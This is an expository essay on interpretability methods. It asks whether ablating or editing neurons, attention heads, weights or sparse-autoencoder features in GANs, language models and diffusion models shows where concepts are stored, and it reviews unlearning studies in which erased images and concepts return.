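Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, praise the 2018 GAN experiments for testing a causal claim instead of only showing that units correlate with objects. But as a further check on networks in general, they recommend ablating weighted combinations of units as well as single ones, and comparing the damage. For trees, one could find the combination of all 512 units that best predicts where trees appear, remove only that combination, and see whether more trees vanish with fewer side effects than when 20 whole units are removed. If so, dividing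 the layer into units would be the wrong way to break it down. But this check wouldn't always separate the concepts. In the two-unit example, the best combination for trees is unit 1 itself, and removing it still weakens hedges and doors.

### Do networks need selective units?

If a network can spread concepts across many units, units that respond mainly to one thing may matter less than they seem to. Researchers argued about this in 2018, using classifiers. Morcos and colleagues measured how selective a unit is for a class of pictures with

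(μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂),

where μ₁ is its average activity on the class that activates it most and μ₂ its average on all the others. A unit with averages of 6 and 2 scores 0.5. They then ablated units and measured the loss in performance. Selective units were no more important than the rest. In one network they were even less important (a correlation of −0.43), mostly because of its early layers. The researchers warned that trying to understand a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

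Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. (Bau was a co-author.) They removed a unit that responds to beds from a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so both sides could be right about their own measurements.

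The damage to the worst-affected class can mislead, because the largest of 365 changes will usually look bad even if all of them are noise. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well. They rotated the layer's activity at random and ablated the new directions, which are just as open to chance, and this hurt the worst-affected classes less than ablating real units did. But selectivity was still a weak guide to which units matter. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review of the dispute, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) reported a correlation of only about 0.22 in strength between a unit's selectivity and the damage to its worst-affected class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

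Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation can't settle whether networks need selective units. It removes a unit from a network that was trained with that unit present, so the damage shows only that this network came to rely on it. They instead added a term to the training objective that punishes or rewards selectivity. In one classifier, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around 2 points. Rewarding selectivity made the classifiers worse.

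The penalty might have only moved selectivity from single units into combinations of units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolutional layers, however, their selectivity hardly changed. This exception matters because Bau and colleagues found the most object units in the last convolutional layer of their classifier.

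The church generator may still depend on its tree units despite these results. A network can learn to work without selective units, but removing them from a network that has learned to use them can still harm its output. The penalty also targeted selectivity for whole classes of picture, whereas a tree unit is selective for an object that occurs in many kinds of scene. In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues found that the classifier units that best match visual concepts tend to be important for many scene classes, so these units could easily score low on class selectivity.

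Leavitt and Morcos weaken the more general claim that any network that draws or recognises trees well must contain tree units. One could test this claim in generators by penalising tree-matching units during training and checking whether the pictures still have convincing trees.

### Removing 20 units and keeping only 20

The ski-resort experiment best addresses several of these problems, although it concerns a classifier. In separate tests, Bau and colleagues removed only the top four units of the last convolutional layer, the top 20, and the other 492.

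| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

The four most important units for this class match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them eliminates more than half of the network's advantage over chance on the class. Removing the top 20 eliminates nearly all of it, while accuracy over all 365 classes only falls from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only those 20 preserves 88% of the advantage. The other classes show the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduces accuracy on that class to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points.

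The comparison makes it unlikely that zeroing the top 20 units did damage simply because zeros are off-distribution. Zeroing the other 492 puts the network in a far more unusual state, yet it harms this task much less, even though it ruins the network as a whole, with accuracy over all classes falling to 2.1%. Redundancy isn't hiding much of the units' role either. Bau and colleagues ranked units by their individual effects, so two units with the same job could both have ended up near the bottom. But if the remaining 492 had contained a good substitute for the top 20, accuracy would have stayed high without the top 20.

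Keeping only the 20 units also rules out some constants and gates. Keeping t but zeroing the constant u in y = max(0, t + u − 2) gives no tree, and neither does zeroing the gate g in y = g × t. Since the classifier still recognises most ski resorts without the other 492 units, none of them can be a constant or gate that this task requires. The 20 could still include constants or gates.

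## If an edit at one place works, is the concept located there?

Switching off 20 units of the church generator removes about half of the tree pixels, so it is tempting to conclude that the generator keeps its trees in those units. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, break this kind of reasoning, which is common in research on language models, into four steps:

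1. Use a rule of thumb to find a place in the network that might be responsible for a behaviour.
2. Run the network on a set of inputs and record its activity.
3. Edit the activity at that place and generate new outputs.
4. If the behaviour changes in the expected way, count this as evidence that the place is responsible for it.

In the tree example, network dissection identifies the candidate neurons and ablation is the edit. The last step is the weak one, because it compares the edited network only with the unedited one and doesn't require trying an edit anywhere else. Hase and colleagues list the 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues among many studies that check a localisation by editing. They point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the place is necessary for the change, that it is the best place to edit, or that edits work better where the localisation is stronger.

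### Facts that can be rewritten almost anywhere

Hase and colleagues tested the last of these points on GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, using 652 facts that it could complete correctly. To find where the model holds a fact, they used causal tracing. In their example, the prompt says that the Space Needle is in the city of, and the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that encode "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then runs the noisy prompt again but restores the activity from the clean run at one place in the network. The tracing effect is

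p(Seattle | noise, clean activity at one place) − p(Seattle | noise).

Hase and colleagues divide the recovered probability by the total loss, so 1 means full recovery. If restoring five neighbouring layers raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5.

They then replaced each fact with a false one at nine different layers. Their main editing method was ROME, which Bau helped to develop. It makes a rank-one change to the weights of one layer, as Bau and colleagues did to rewrite GANs. If the best place to edit a fact were where the model stores it, edits should succeed more often at layers with a large tracing effect. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised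 this to only 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how powerful ROME is. On average, it achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing did hardly better on a more demanding measure, whether the edit carried over to reworded prompts. There, the layer alone explained 27.9% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts instead of replacing them and, in a separate test, locating facts by zeroing activity, as Bau and colleagues do. Neither change made localisation a useful guide to editing.

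They suggest that information accumulates over many layers, so a strong edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, tracing could correctly identify where the model carries a fact without helping to choose where to edit it.

Causal tracing may also be too unstable to locate single facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes how tracing one fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, leads to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Averages over many facts can be more informative. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares average tracing effects with average edit success across the layers of two models and reports a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

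### Random heads that work just as well

Wang and Veitch compared places in a language model, Alpaca-7B, by the best edit they could find for each. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each of the model's 32 layers has 32 attention heads, components that pass information between words, for a total of 1,024. For each head, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, to tell from the head's output whether an answer was true. They took the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the candidate location for truthfulness.

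They first used the edit from earlier work, which adds a fixed vector to each chosen head. The vector points from the head's average activity on false answers to its average on true ones. They scored the edited model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so that empty answers couldn't score well. Editing the chosen heads gave clearly higher scores than editing random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Most people would take this as strong evidence that the chosen heads are special.

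However, the comparison favoured the chosen heads, because the same activity determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. If a head's activity hardly differs between true and false answers, the difference between its averages for the two is mostly noise. The random heads therefore received worse edits.

To remove this disadvantage, Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads. It adds

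⟨a, o⟩ W b

to the result of a layer, where o is the output of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that combines these outputs, and ⟨a, o⟩ is a single number that sets the strength of the edit. Training adjusts the lists of numbers a and b to make true answers more likely relative to false ones. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch allow b to be nonzero only for those heads.

With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as full fine-tuning, which adjusts the matrix W in every layer. But the same random heads that had performed so badly before often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five had a high probing accuracy.

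The location may still matter somewhat. The other 19 single heads fell short, although training might have missed their best edits. The chosen heads also kept a slight advantage when the test was to rank given answers instead of writing new ones. But the edit is less local than it sounds. Wang and Veitch restrict b, which controls where the edit writes, but they describe no restriction on a, so the edit can read from all 32 heads in the layer. A random head might work partly because it can pass on information from the others.

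Even so, the experiment seriously undermines the four-step inference. A successful edit shows that editing that place can change the behaviour. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense in which a behaviour is located at a place if editing a random place works equally well, and they seem right.

### When the location is known

The probes and causal tracing may have picked the wrong places. Several experiments avoid this problem by putting the information in a known place first. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, trained two language models on facts about fictitious authors but updated only a random 10% of the value vectors, the weights that many researchers think store facts. They then tried four methods to make the models forget these facts, changing either the same 10% or a different random 10%. Using the true location did not reliably give a better balance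 between forgetting those facts and keeping others (all p-values were above 0.3).

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) also put facts into known parameters in *Storage Is Not Strategy*. A localisation score identified these parameters almost perfectly (0.981, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they were the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts. An edit through LoRA, which trains a small matrix added to the existing weights, was better for 35 of the 36. The best place to erase a fact therefore had little to do with where it was stored.

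Editing the right location can matter more for keeping information erased than for suppressing it at first. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained personal details of invented people into known weights and then tried to remove them. SimNPO, an unlearning method that could change any weights, suppressed email addresses nearly as well as an edit restricted to the right weights, even though its changes were barely more concentrated on those weights than chance (0.515, against 0.915 for the restricted edit). The researchers then trained the altered models on other people's details and checked whether the erased ones came back. The model with the restricted edit leaked the fewest email addresses, but for numerical details the two methods were equally resistant to this retraining.

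This is some evidence that location matters, but the two methods also used different training objectives. A fairer test would apply the same objective to the right weights and to an equal number of random weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then try to bring the information back.

Other work also supports localisation when robustness is the measure. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares components chosen in several ways with random ones, keeping the number of parameters equal, and reports a stark difference in the robustness of edits between selection methods. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), ablating the vectors that encode a concept removed the associated knowledge, whereas existing unlearning methods barely changed those vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge. However, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that its own findings contradict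 studies of unlearning and editing, which often report that chosen places far outperform random ones.

A successful edit at one place can support the claim that the concept is located there if the edit leaves little room for tuning, changes the target and little else, and works better than a comparable edit elsewhere. The last condition matters most because, without it, similar edits might work just as well in many other places.

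### Edits to text-to-image models

Some localisation methods for text-to-image models satisfy the first condition well. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) ranks the blocks of a diffusion model by how much the words for a concept contribute to the image through each block. To check the ranking, it gives the top blocks a prompt without the concept and the other blocks the full prompt. This edit is not trained to remove the concept, so its success is more informative than that of a fitted edit. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly swaps activity to find the attention layers that determine the content of text in a picture.

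These methods show where the prompt influences the picture, which may not be where the model stores the information needed to draw the concept. One block could take in the word "tree" and pass on a signal that other blocks turn into branches and leaves. Withholding the word from the first block would remove the tree, even though the other blocks draw most of it. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) summarises related evidence that some attention layers bring in content from the prompt while others deal more with the picture's layout.

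A GAN generator has no prompt, so the random vector and the weights determine both whether the image includes a tree and how the tree looks. Removing tree units could interfere with either the choice to include a tree or the process of drawing it.

### How much freedom did the GAN edits have?

Wang and Veitch's result doesn't transfer directly to the GAN experiments. In their formula, an edit to one head has 4,096 numbers to train in a and 128 in b. Ablation has none, and the 2020 tree experiment didn't even choose units by the effect of removing them. Removing trees and leaving a realistic church is therefore much more surprising when ablation does it than when a trained edit does.

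The 2018 search had more freedom because it optimised the choice of units for their effect. Choosing 20 of 512 units is equivalent to making about 118 yes-or-no decisions, which is far less freedom than 4,224 adjustable numbers provide, but not negligible.

In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) improved language models' performance on tasks by only switching off attention heads. They zeroed each head in turn, shortlisted the ten whose removal most improved performance on a task, and tried every combination of up to three. In one model, the best combination raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions they had not used in the search. Most gains in other models and tasks were below 3 percentage points.

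It would be odd to conclude that the model's bad arithmetic is located in those heads. Nguyen and colleagues offer a better explanation, using a simplified model with two tasks. One task needs an input feature that the other should ignore, and they prove that training can concentrate this feature in one head. Removing that head harms the task that needs the feature and improves the other. An experimenter who measured only the improvement would miss the head's role in the first task. They don't claim that this happens in the real models, and they acknowledge that ablation doesn't reveal what the removed heads compute.

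The GAN experiments also share the bias that Wang and Veitch found in the usual edit. Dissection selects units that are highly active on trees, so zeroing them would change the pictures more than zeroing random units, as with the artifact units. Insertion has the same problem. A unit unrelated to trees has nearly the same average value where trees appear as elsewhere, so forcing it to that value would do little. Having a larger effect than 20 random units would therefore be a fairly easy test for the tree units to pass.

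### Looking for tree units that don't match trees

A harder test would look for an equally effective set among the units that dissection did not match to trees:

1. Divide the 512 units of layer4 into the 100 that best match trees and the other 412.
2. Search each group for the 20 units whose removal eliminates the most tree pixels. Start all units at the same weight, because the original search gives a head start to units with a high IoU.
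3. On new pictures, weaken the more effective of the two ablations until both remove the same share of tree pixels.
4. Compare how much each ablation changes everything else, including buildings, grass and sky.

Searching both groups matters because comparing an optimised set with one chosen only by IoU would be unfair. The third step follows *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), which scales edits at different places in a language model so that they have the same effect, then compares their side effects. Without this step, a weak edit could look precise only because it does little.

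Suppose that ablating the matched units removes 30% of the tree pixels, and that ablating a set found by searching the other units does the same. If the first ablation also removes 2% of the building pixels and the second removes 25%, this would be good evidence that the trees depend specifically on the matched units. The result would be more convincing because the other units are the larger group, which gives the search more sets to choose from. If both ablations remove only 2% of the building pixels, the success of the first would be no reason to locate trees in the matched units.

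If removing an alternative set of units eliminated trees equally well, the result could have more than one explanation. The generator might use both sets to draw trees. Removing them together should then eliminate many more trees than removing either one alone. Dissection might also have missed some genuine tree units. For example, a unit that is active on the ground just below a tree could help draw the trunk, because later layers mix neighbouring positions, but it would overlap little with the tree itself. Looking at where the alternative units are active would help identify such cases.

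Bau and colleagues report no such search for trees, but their ski-resort experiment comes close to providing this control for a classifier. Removing the top 20 units did far more damage than removing all of the other 492, so it is unlikely that any 20 of those 492 could do as much. It is still possible, because removing some units can upset a balance that removing all of them would preserve. This is much better evidence of localisation than the tree removal. But they chose the 20 units for their effect on accuracy, so the experiment localises the ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, and doesn't show that any of the units represents snow or mountains.

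## What has removing neurons from diffusion models shown?

If turning off 20 units makes a tree disappear, the generator may no longer be able to draw it, or it may only have lost the signal that normally leads to it. Nobody has reported testing which is true for the church generator. Researchers have tested this for diffusion models because they remove neurons from them to prevent the copying of private or copyrighted pictures, and a copy that can be brought back is still a risk.

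### One picture, many passes

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in perhaps 50 small steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. In text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion, another network first converts the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, which the main network receives at every step. A GAN generator runs once per picture, whereas a diffusion model uses the same units at every step, on inputs that range from pure noise to a nearly finished picture. A unit can therefore have different effects at different steps, and later steps may repair damage from earlier ones.

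The prompt usually enters through cross-attention layers, which compute

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

where Q comes from the picture, K and V come from the text embedding, and d is a fixed scaling number. For each position in the picture, the softmax gives every word a weight, and the layer mixes the words' rows of V in those proportions. V depends only on the text, so it is the same at every step and for every starting noise.

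### A few neurons for each copied picture

Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training pictures almost exactly when given their captions. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible, counting each output of the layers that compute V as a neuron.

They needed a quick way to detect copying. With an ordinary prompt, the first denoising step differs a lot from one starting noise to another, but with a memorised caption it is nearly the same each time. They turned this similarity into a score and treated a prompt as memorised if it scored above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the mean for 50,000 ordinary prompts. NeMo then selects neurons for each caption as follows:

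1. Compute z = (a − μ)/σ for every neuron, where a is its activity on the caption, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation on ordinary prompts. A neuron with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 that reaches 5 has a z of 6.
2. Switch off all neurons with a z above 5 or below −5. If the score is still too high, lower this threshold by 0.25, add the most active neurons in each layer, and repeat.
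3. Switch the neurons back on, layer by layer and then one by one, and drop any whose return leaves the score below 0.428.

For exact copies, the median number of neurons left was 4, and for 28 captions only one was left. Switching off the remaining neurons lowered the similarity between generated and training pictures from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. As with the artifact units, random neurons are a fairly easy comparison. Two neurons, one associated with people and one with podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the captions that produced exact copies. Switching off up to 750 neurons did not noticeably harm ordinary pictures.

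Hintersdorf and colleagues describe these neurons as "responsible" for memorisation, but also say that the neurons trigger the copying and other parts of the network carry it out. The cross-attention formula supports this weaker claim. Since V depends only on the text, a neuron in V carries only information from the caption, and switching it off blocks part of that information.

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, made the stronger claim that memorised images can be "located and deleted". They looked in the feed-forward layers, which process the picture, and used "neuron" to mean a single weight. They scored each weight with Wanda, a rule from work on language models that multiplies the weight's size by the overall size of its input. They then selected weights that scored in the top 1% of their row and higher on memorised captions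 than on an empty prompt. Repeating this with ten different groups of ten captions produced strongly overlapping sets of weights, and zeroing the weights found with one group also reduced copying for captions outside that group.

This suggests that memorised pictures share a location, but the comparison with an empty prompt is weak. Weights that respond to any detailed text could also score higher on captions than on no text, and different groups of captions would then select the same weights. A better test would have measured how much the sets overlap with those that ordinary prompts select.

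### The copies come back

All five researchers who developed NeMo later took part in a test that undermined its strongest interpretation. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 memorised prompts and focusing on exact copies. They then checked whether text embeddings other than those of the original captions could still produce the pictures. They counted a picture as copied if at least one of ten attempts was close enough to it.

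| | Share copied with the original caption | Share copied with other embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised pictures, nothing removed | 0.98 | – |
| Memorised pictures, after NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Memorised pictures, after Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Pictures never memorised, nothing removed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last row is an essential control because a text embedding contains many numbers and might describe a picture in enough detail for any competent model to draw it. For pictures that the model had never memorised, the new embeddings raised the average similarity from 0.17 to 0.48, well short of the 0.7 that counts as a copy. The information needed to reproduce the memorised pictures must therefore have come largely from the weights that remained.

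Wanda worked perfectly when judged only by the original captions. Removing 10% of the weights instead of 1% stopped the copies from coming back but seriously damaged the model's other pictures. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.0, where copying returned after both methods, rising from 0.06 to 1.00 for NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.53 for Wanda.

We should expect NeMo's failure if the neurons it removes only pass on the caption, because another embedding can reach the rest of the network through the neurons that are still on. Wanda's failure is more informative because Wanda removes weights that process the picture itself.

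### Is a memorised picture spread over the whole network?

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that memorisation isn't local. They collected 100 embeddings that all produced the same memorised picture and compared the network's activity for each. The activity varied about as much as it did across 100 captions for different memorised pictures. NeMo and Wanda also selected different weights to remove depending on which of these embeddings was used. For Wanda, the overlap between selections (IoU) was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was above 0.8 outside the first layer, mainly because NeMo found few or no neurons in those layers and the measure counts two empty selections as perfect agreement.

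This is good evidence that one caption is not enough to find everything that contributes to a copy, but weaker evidence that the memorized picture is not stored in a particular place. The comparison of activity covers only the first denoising step, when the image is still noise, and different embeddings could lead to the same internal state later. NeMo and Wanda also identify different layers as important, but they search different kinds of layer, so they could never have selected the same weights.

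Retraining the whole model worked much better, reducing the share of pictures that other embeddings could recover to 0.02 without harming image quality. Retraining only small added matrices failed. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that removal has to be global. That may be good practical advice, but Wang and Veitch showed for local edits that an edit's success is poor evidence of where something is stored. The same problem applies here, because changing every weight would also work if the picture were stored in a few places that nobody had found.

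These results come from two old models. Later models learned from collections with fewer duplicates and copy less, so researchers have few known copies to test. A memorised picture is also an unusual thing to remove because it is one fixed image, while a concept such as trees looks different in every scene. When Kowalczuk and colleagues tried two methods designed to remove whole concepts, they still recovered 98% and 97% of the memorised pictures by using other embeddings. Removing a concept is evidently a different task from removing a copy, so the results for copies can't show what happens to concepts.

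### Concept neurons that work in reverse

The term "concept neurons" for diffusion models comes from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*. Their neurons are single weights in attention layers, and switching them off makes an object appear. They start with a few photographs of a particular subject, such as someone's cat, and a loss L that is low when the model draws this subject well. Shrinking a weight θ by a small fraction s changes the loss by about

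−s · θ · ∂L/∂θ.

Liu and colleagues look for weights θ where θ · ∂L/∂θ, the weight times the slope of the loss L, stays clearly positive as the weight shrinks, and set them to zero. Shrinking such a weight lowers the loss. For example, if θ is 2 and the slope is 0.3, shrinking the weight by 10% lowers the loss by about 0.06. With these weights set to zero, the model draws a particular cat when the prompt includes a made-up name for it.

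The photographs guided the choice of which weights to zero, out of a great many, and making that choice is itself a kind of training. This explains the result better than saying that the weights had the function of suppressing this cat, which the model had probably never encountered. We would have to assign them that function if we called a unit a tree unit because trees vanish without it. The result is impressive as control, but it tells us very little about what the weights did before they were zeroed.

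In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) use Wanda to remove styles and objects. To remove Van Gogh's style, they compare prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" with "a cat", a much better comparison than an empty prompt. They select weights from roughly the first 10 of 50 denoising steps, and find that zeroing about 0.12% of the model's weights removes the chosen concept. They call the removal permanent and report that it resists several attacks. But Wanda also seemed to have deleted the memorised pictures until Kowalczuk and colleagues tried other embeddings. *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* (2024) likewise attributes the fragility of earlier erasing methods to concept neurons that become active again under other prompts.

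### Learned features instead of neurons

Since a neuron may take part in several concepts, some researchers look for better components with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity x as a longer list of features z, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs x from them:

z = TopK(W₁(x − b)), x̂ = W₂z + b.

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained such a network on activity from all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion. They needed only about two features on average to identify an object, and these were active on the object in many styles. To remove the object, they multiplied its features by a negative number, which goes further than setting them to zero. A classifier then failed to recognise the object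 in 84% of the pictures.

A ruined picture also counts as a success on that measure. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of this approach in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* and found visible artifacts in 43% to 61% of the altered pictures, compared with 1% to 2% of unaltered ones. With one version, SAeUron, at a typical strength, 27.6% of the altered activity values fell outside their original range. An automatic judge counted the artifacts, and people who checked a smaller sample from another version found more than it did.

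Cassano and colleagues then used the features only to find the object, and replaced the activity at those positions with activity from parts of the same picture where the object was absent. This is close to the test proposed earlier for tree units, which would set them to the values they take where there are no trees, instead of to zero. For SAeUron, artifacts fell from 57% to 16%, while the removal rate hardly changed, from 87% to 85%. This result suggests that much of the damage came from the unnatural values and not from the loss of the object. However, the replacement had to include a margin of one position around the object. Without it, the removal rate was only 49%, so the neighbouring positions evidently held enough information to restore the object in many pictures.

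Removed objects could also return when prompts were designed to bring them back. Cywiński and Deja had reported that SAeUron strongly resisted such prompts, but when Cassano and colleagues used this kind of prompt to test object removal, SAeUron's removal rate fell from 84% to 34%. The rate for their own replacement method fell from 85% to 28%.

It is also unclear whether the learned features separate concepts cleanly. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) say in *SAEmnesia* that a concept is often spread over many features, and Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) say in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that related concepts share features. Both groups therefore change the autoencoder's training to separate concepts. This may make concepts easier to remove, but separation produced by that training is weaker evidence that the diffusion model itself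 keeps them apart.

### Losing the route or losing the concept

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani, Bau and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a model could stop drawing something. Its guidance could steer away from the concept while the ability to draw it remains, or the model could become unable to draw it under any conditions. They tested seven erasing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten kinds of object, including churches, and three art styles. These methods edit or retrain weights rather than remove neurons, but the distinction applies to both.

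For each method, they measured how often a classifier recognised the erased concept when the model received its name, when it received other text embeddings, and when it had to finish a picture that the original model had begun. Four of the methods show the range of results:

| Method | Concept's name | Other embeddings | Picture begun by the original model (10 of 50 steps) | Unrelated concepts |
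|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

When the model is prompted with only the concept's name, all four methods appear successful. UCE and ESD-x change only the cross-attention weights, where the text enters the model, and leave most of its ability to generate the concept intact. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely, and the concept rarely returns.

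The partly finished pictures already contain some information about the concept, so an altered model might finish them correctly even if it retained little information about the concept itself. But the model altered by gradient ascent finished only 3.2% of them correctly, so starting from these pictures doesn't guarantee a correct result. The high figures for UCE and ESD-x therefore probably reflect an ability that those models still have.

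The more thorough methods also damage unrelated concepts more. That makes it harder to say that they removed one concept, since a model that draws everything worse will draw churches worse too. Passing several tests also doesn't guarantee that a concept is gone. In some cases, adding extra noise during generation brought back a church after two different searches for inputs that would produce one had failed.

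### What this means for the trees

The church generator has no prompt, but its latent vector determines what the picture will contain, as a prompt would. Switching off 20 units in layer4 does not change any weights in later layers, including those that turn a tree signal into branches and leaves. Almost half of the tree pixels remain, so the altered generator can still draw trees. Even if trees had vanished from all 10,000 pictures, that would have shown only that random latent vectors rarely or never lead to trees while the units are off. Other vectors might still produce trees through the remaining 492 units, just as other embeddings brought back the memorised pictures.

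One could search for such vectors and, as a control, run the same search for an object the generator never learned to draw, such as a bed. If the search found convincing trees but no beds, the ablation would have disabled the generator's usual way of drawing trees but not every way. If it found neither, the 20 units might be necessary for trees, though a better search could still find some.

A generator may still be able to make an object that disappears from its pictures after ablation. Even so, the 20 units do help produce the trees that disappear.

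## Does causing trees to appear amount to representing trees?

Many things inside the church generator help to produce trees without standing for them. The weights of every layer do, and so does the step that rescales the activity between layers. If the 20 tree units are different, it must be because of more than their effect on the picture. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, say that mainstream philosophical theories require three things of a pattern of activity that represents a feature. They take the list from Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023):

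- Information: the pattern carries information about the feature.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can, at least in principle, get the feature wrong.

Harding treats these conditions as components that different theories share, not as a definition, and tries to make each one testable. Her examples come from language models, where the feature belongs to the input, such as whether a word in a sentence is a noun. The church generator's input is a list of random numbers and the tree is in the output, so the conditions need some adjustment to apply to it.

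### Information and use

Harding measures information as the amount by which knowing the activity h reduces uncertainty about the feature Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H is uncertainty in bits. To show that this is above zero, one trains a probe to predict the feature from the activity and tests it on new examples. The kitchen generator's window unit, which predicts large windows with 78.2% accuracy, gives a rough idea of the size. Half of the test pictures have a large window, so without the unit the uncertainty is 1 bit. With it, at most 0.76 bits remain, so the unit carries at least 0.24 bits about large windows.

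Dissection shows that the tree units carry information about trees, but a thing can easily carry information about something without representing it. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With the right instruments, someone could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

For the second condition, Harding describes an intervention that makes the activity less informative about the feature without affecting information about anything else. The output should then get worse in a way that fits the feature. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the intervention removes information about whether the subject is singular, both probabilities should move towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't count, even if it made the model's answers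 worse.

Setting tree units to zero is closer to Harding's "modify" intervention, which replaces one message with another, than to "ablate", which is what Harding calls it. Suppose a probe gives a tree a probability of 0.9 when the units are active and 0.02 when they are at zero. The uncertainty in its output falls from 0.47 bits to 0.14, because 0.02 is closer to certainty than 0.9 is. Treating the intervention as "modify" gives a sharper prediction, that the tree should vanish and the picture should look as it would without one. Bau and colleagues found roughly that, so the evidence for use is good. The intervention must also leave other information alone, and the evidence for that is weaker because the counts of other objects are missing.

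### What could a tree unit get wrong?

Harding tests for misrepresentation by looking at a system's failures. Suppose a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its internal activity indicates that "waltzes" is a verb. If someone changes that activity to indicate a noun, the model should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

To do the same with a generator, we need something for the tree units to be wrong about. If that is the finished picture, a unit is wrong when it is active where no tree appears, or inactive where one does. Correcting these errors can't improve the picture in the way the test requires, because switching off the tree signal where there is no tree still leaves no tree. And when the units are right, this is partly because their activity helped determine whether a tree appeared.

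It is unclear whether the rest of the layer could instead provide a standard for when the tree units are wrong. If the other units at a position all fit a blank wall, active tree units would conflict with them, but that doesn't explain why the tree units should be the ones in error. A text-to-image model has a better standard, because a user can ask for a church without trees. The church generator has no such request to compare its units against, since its input is a random vector.

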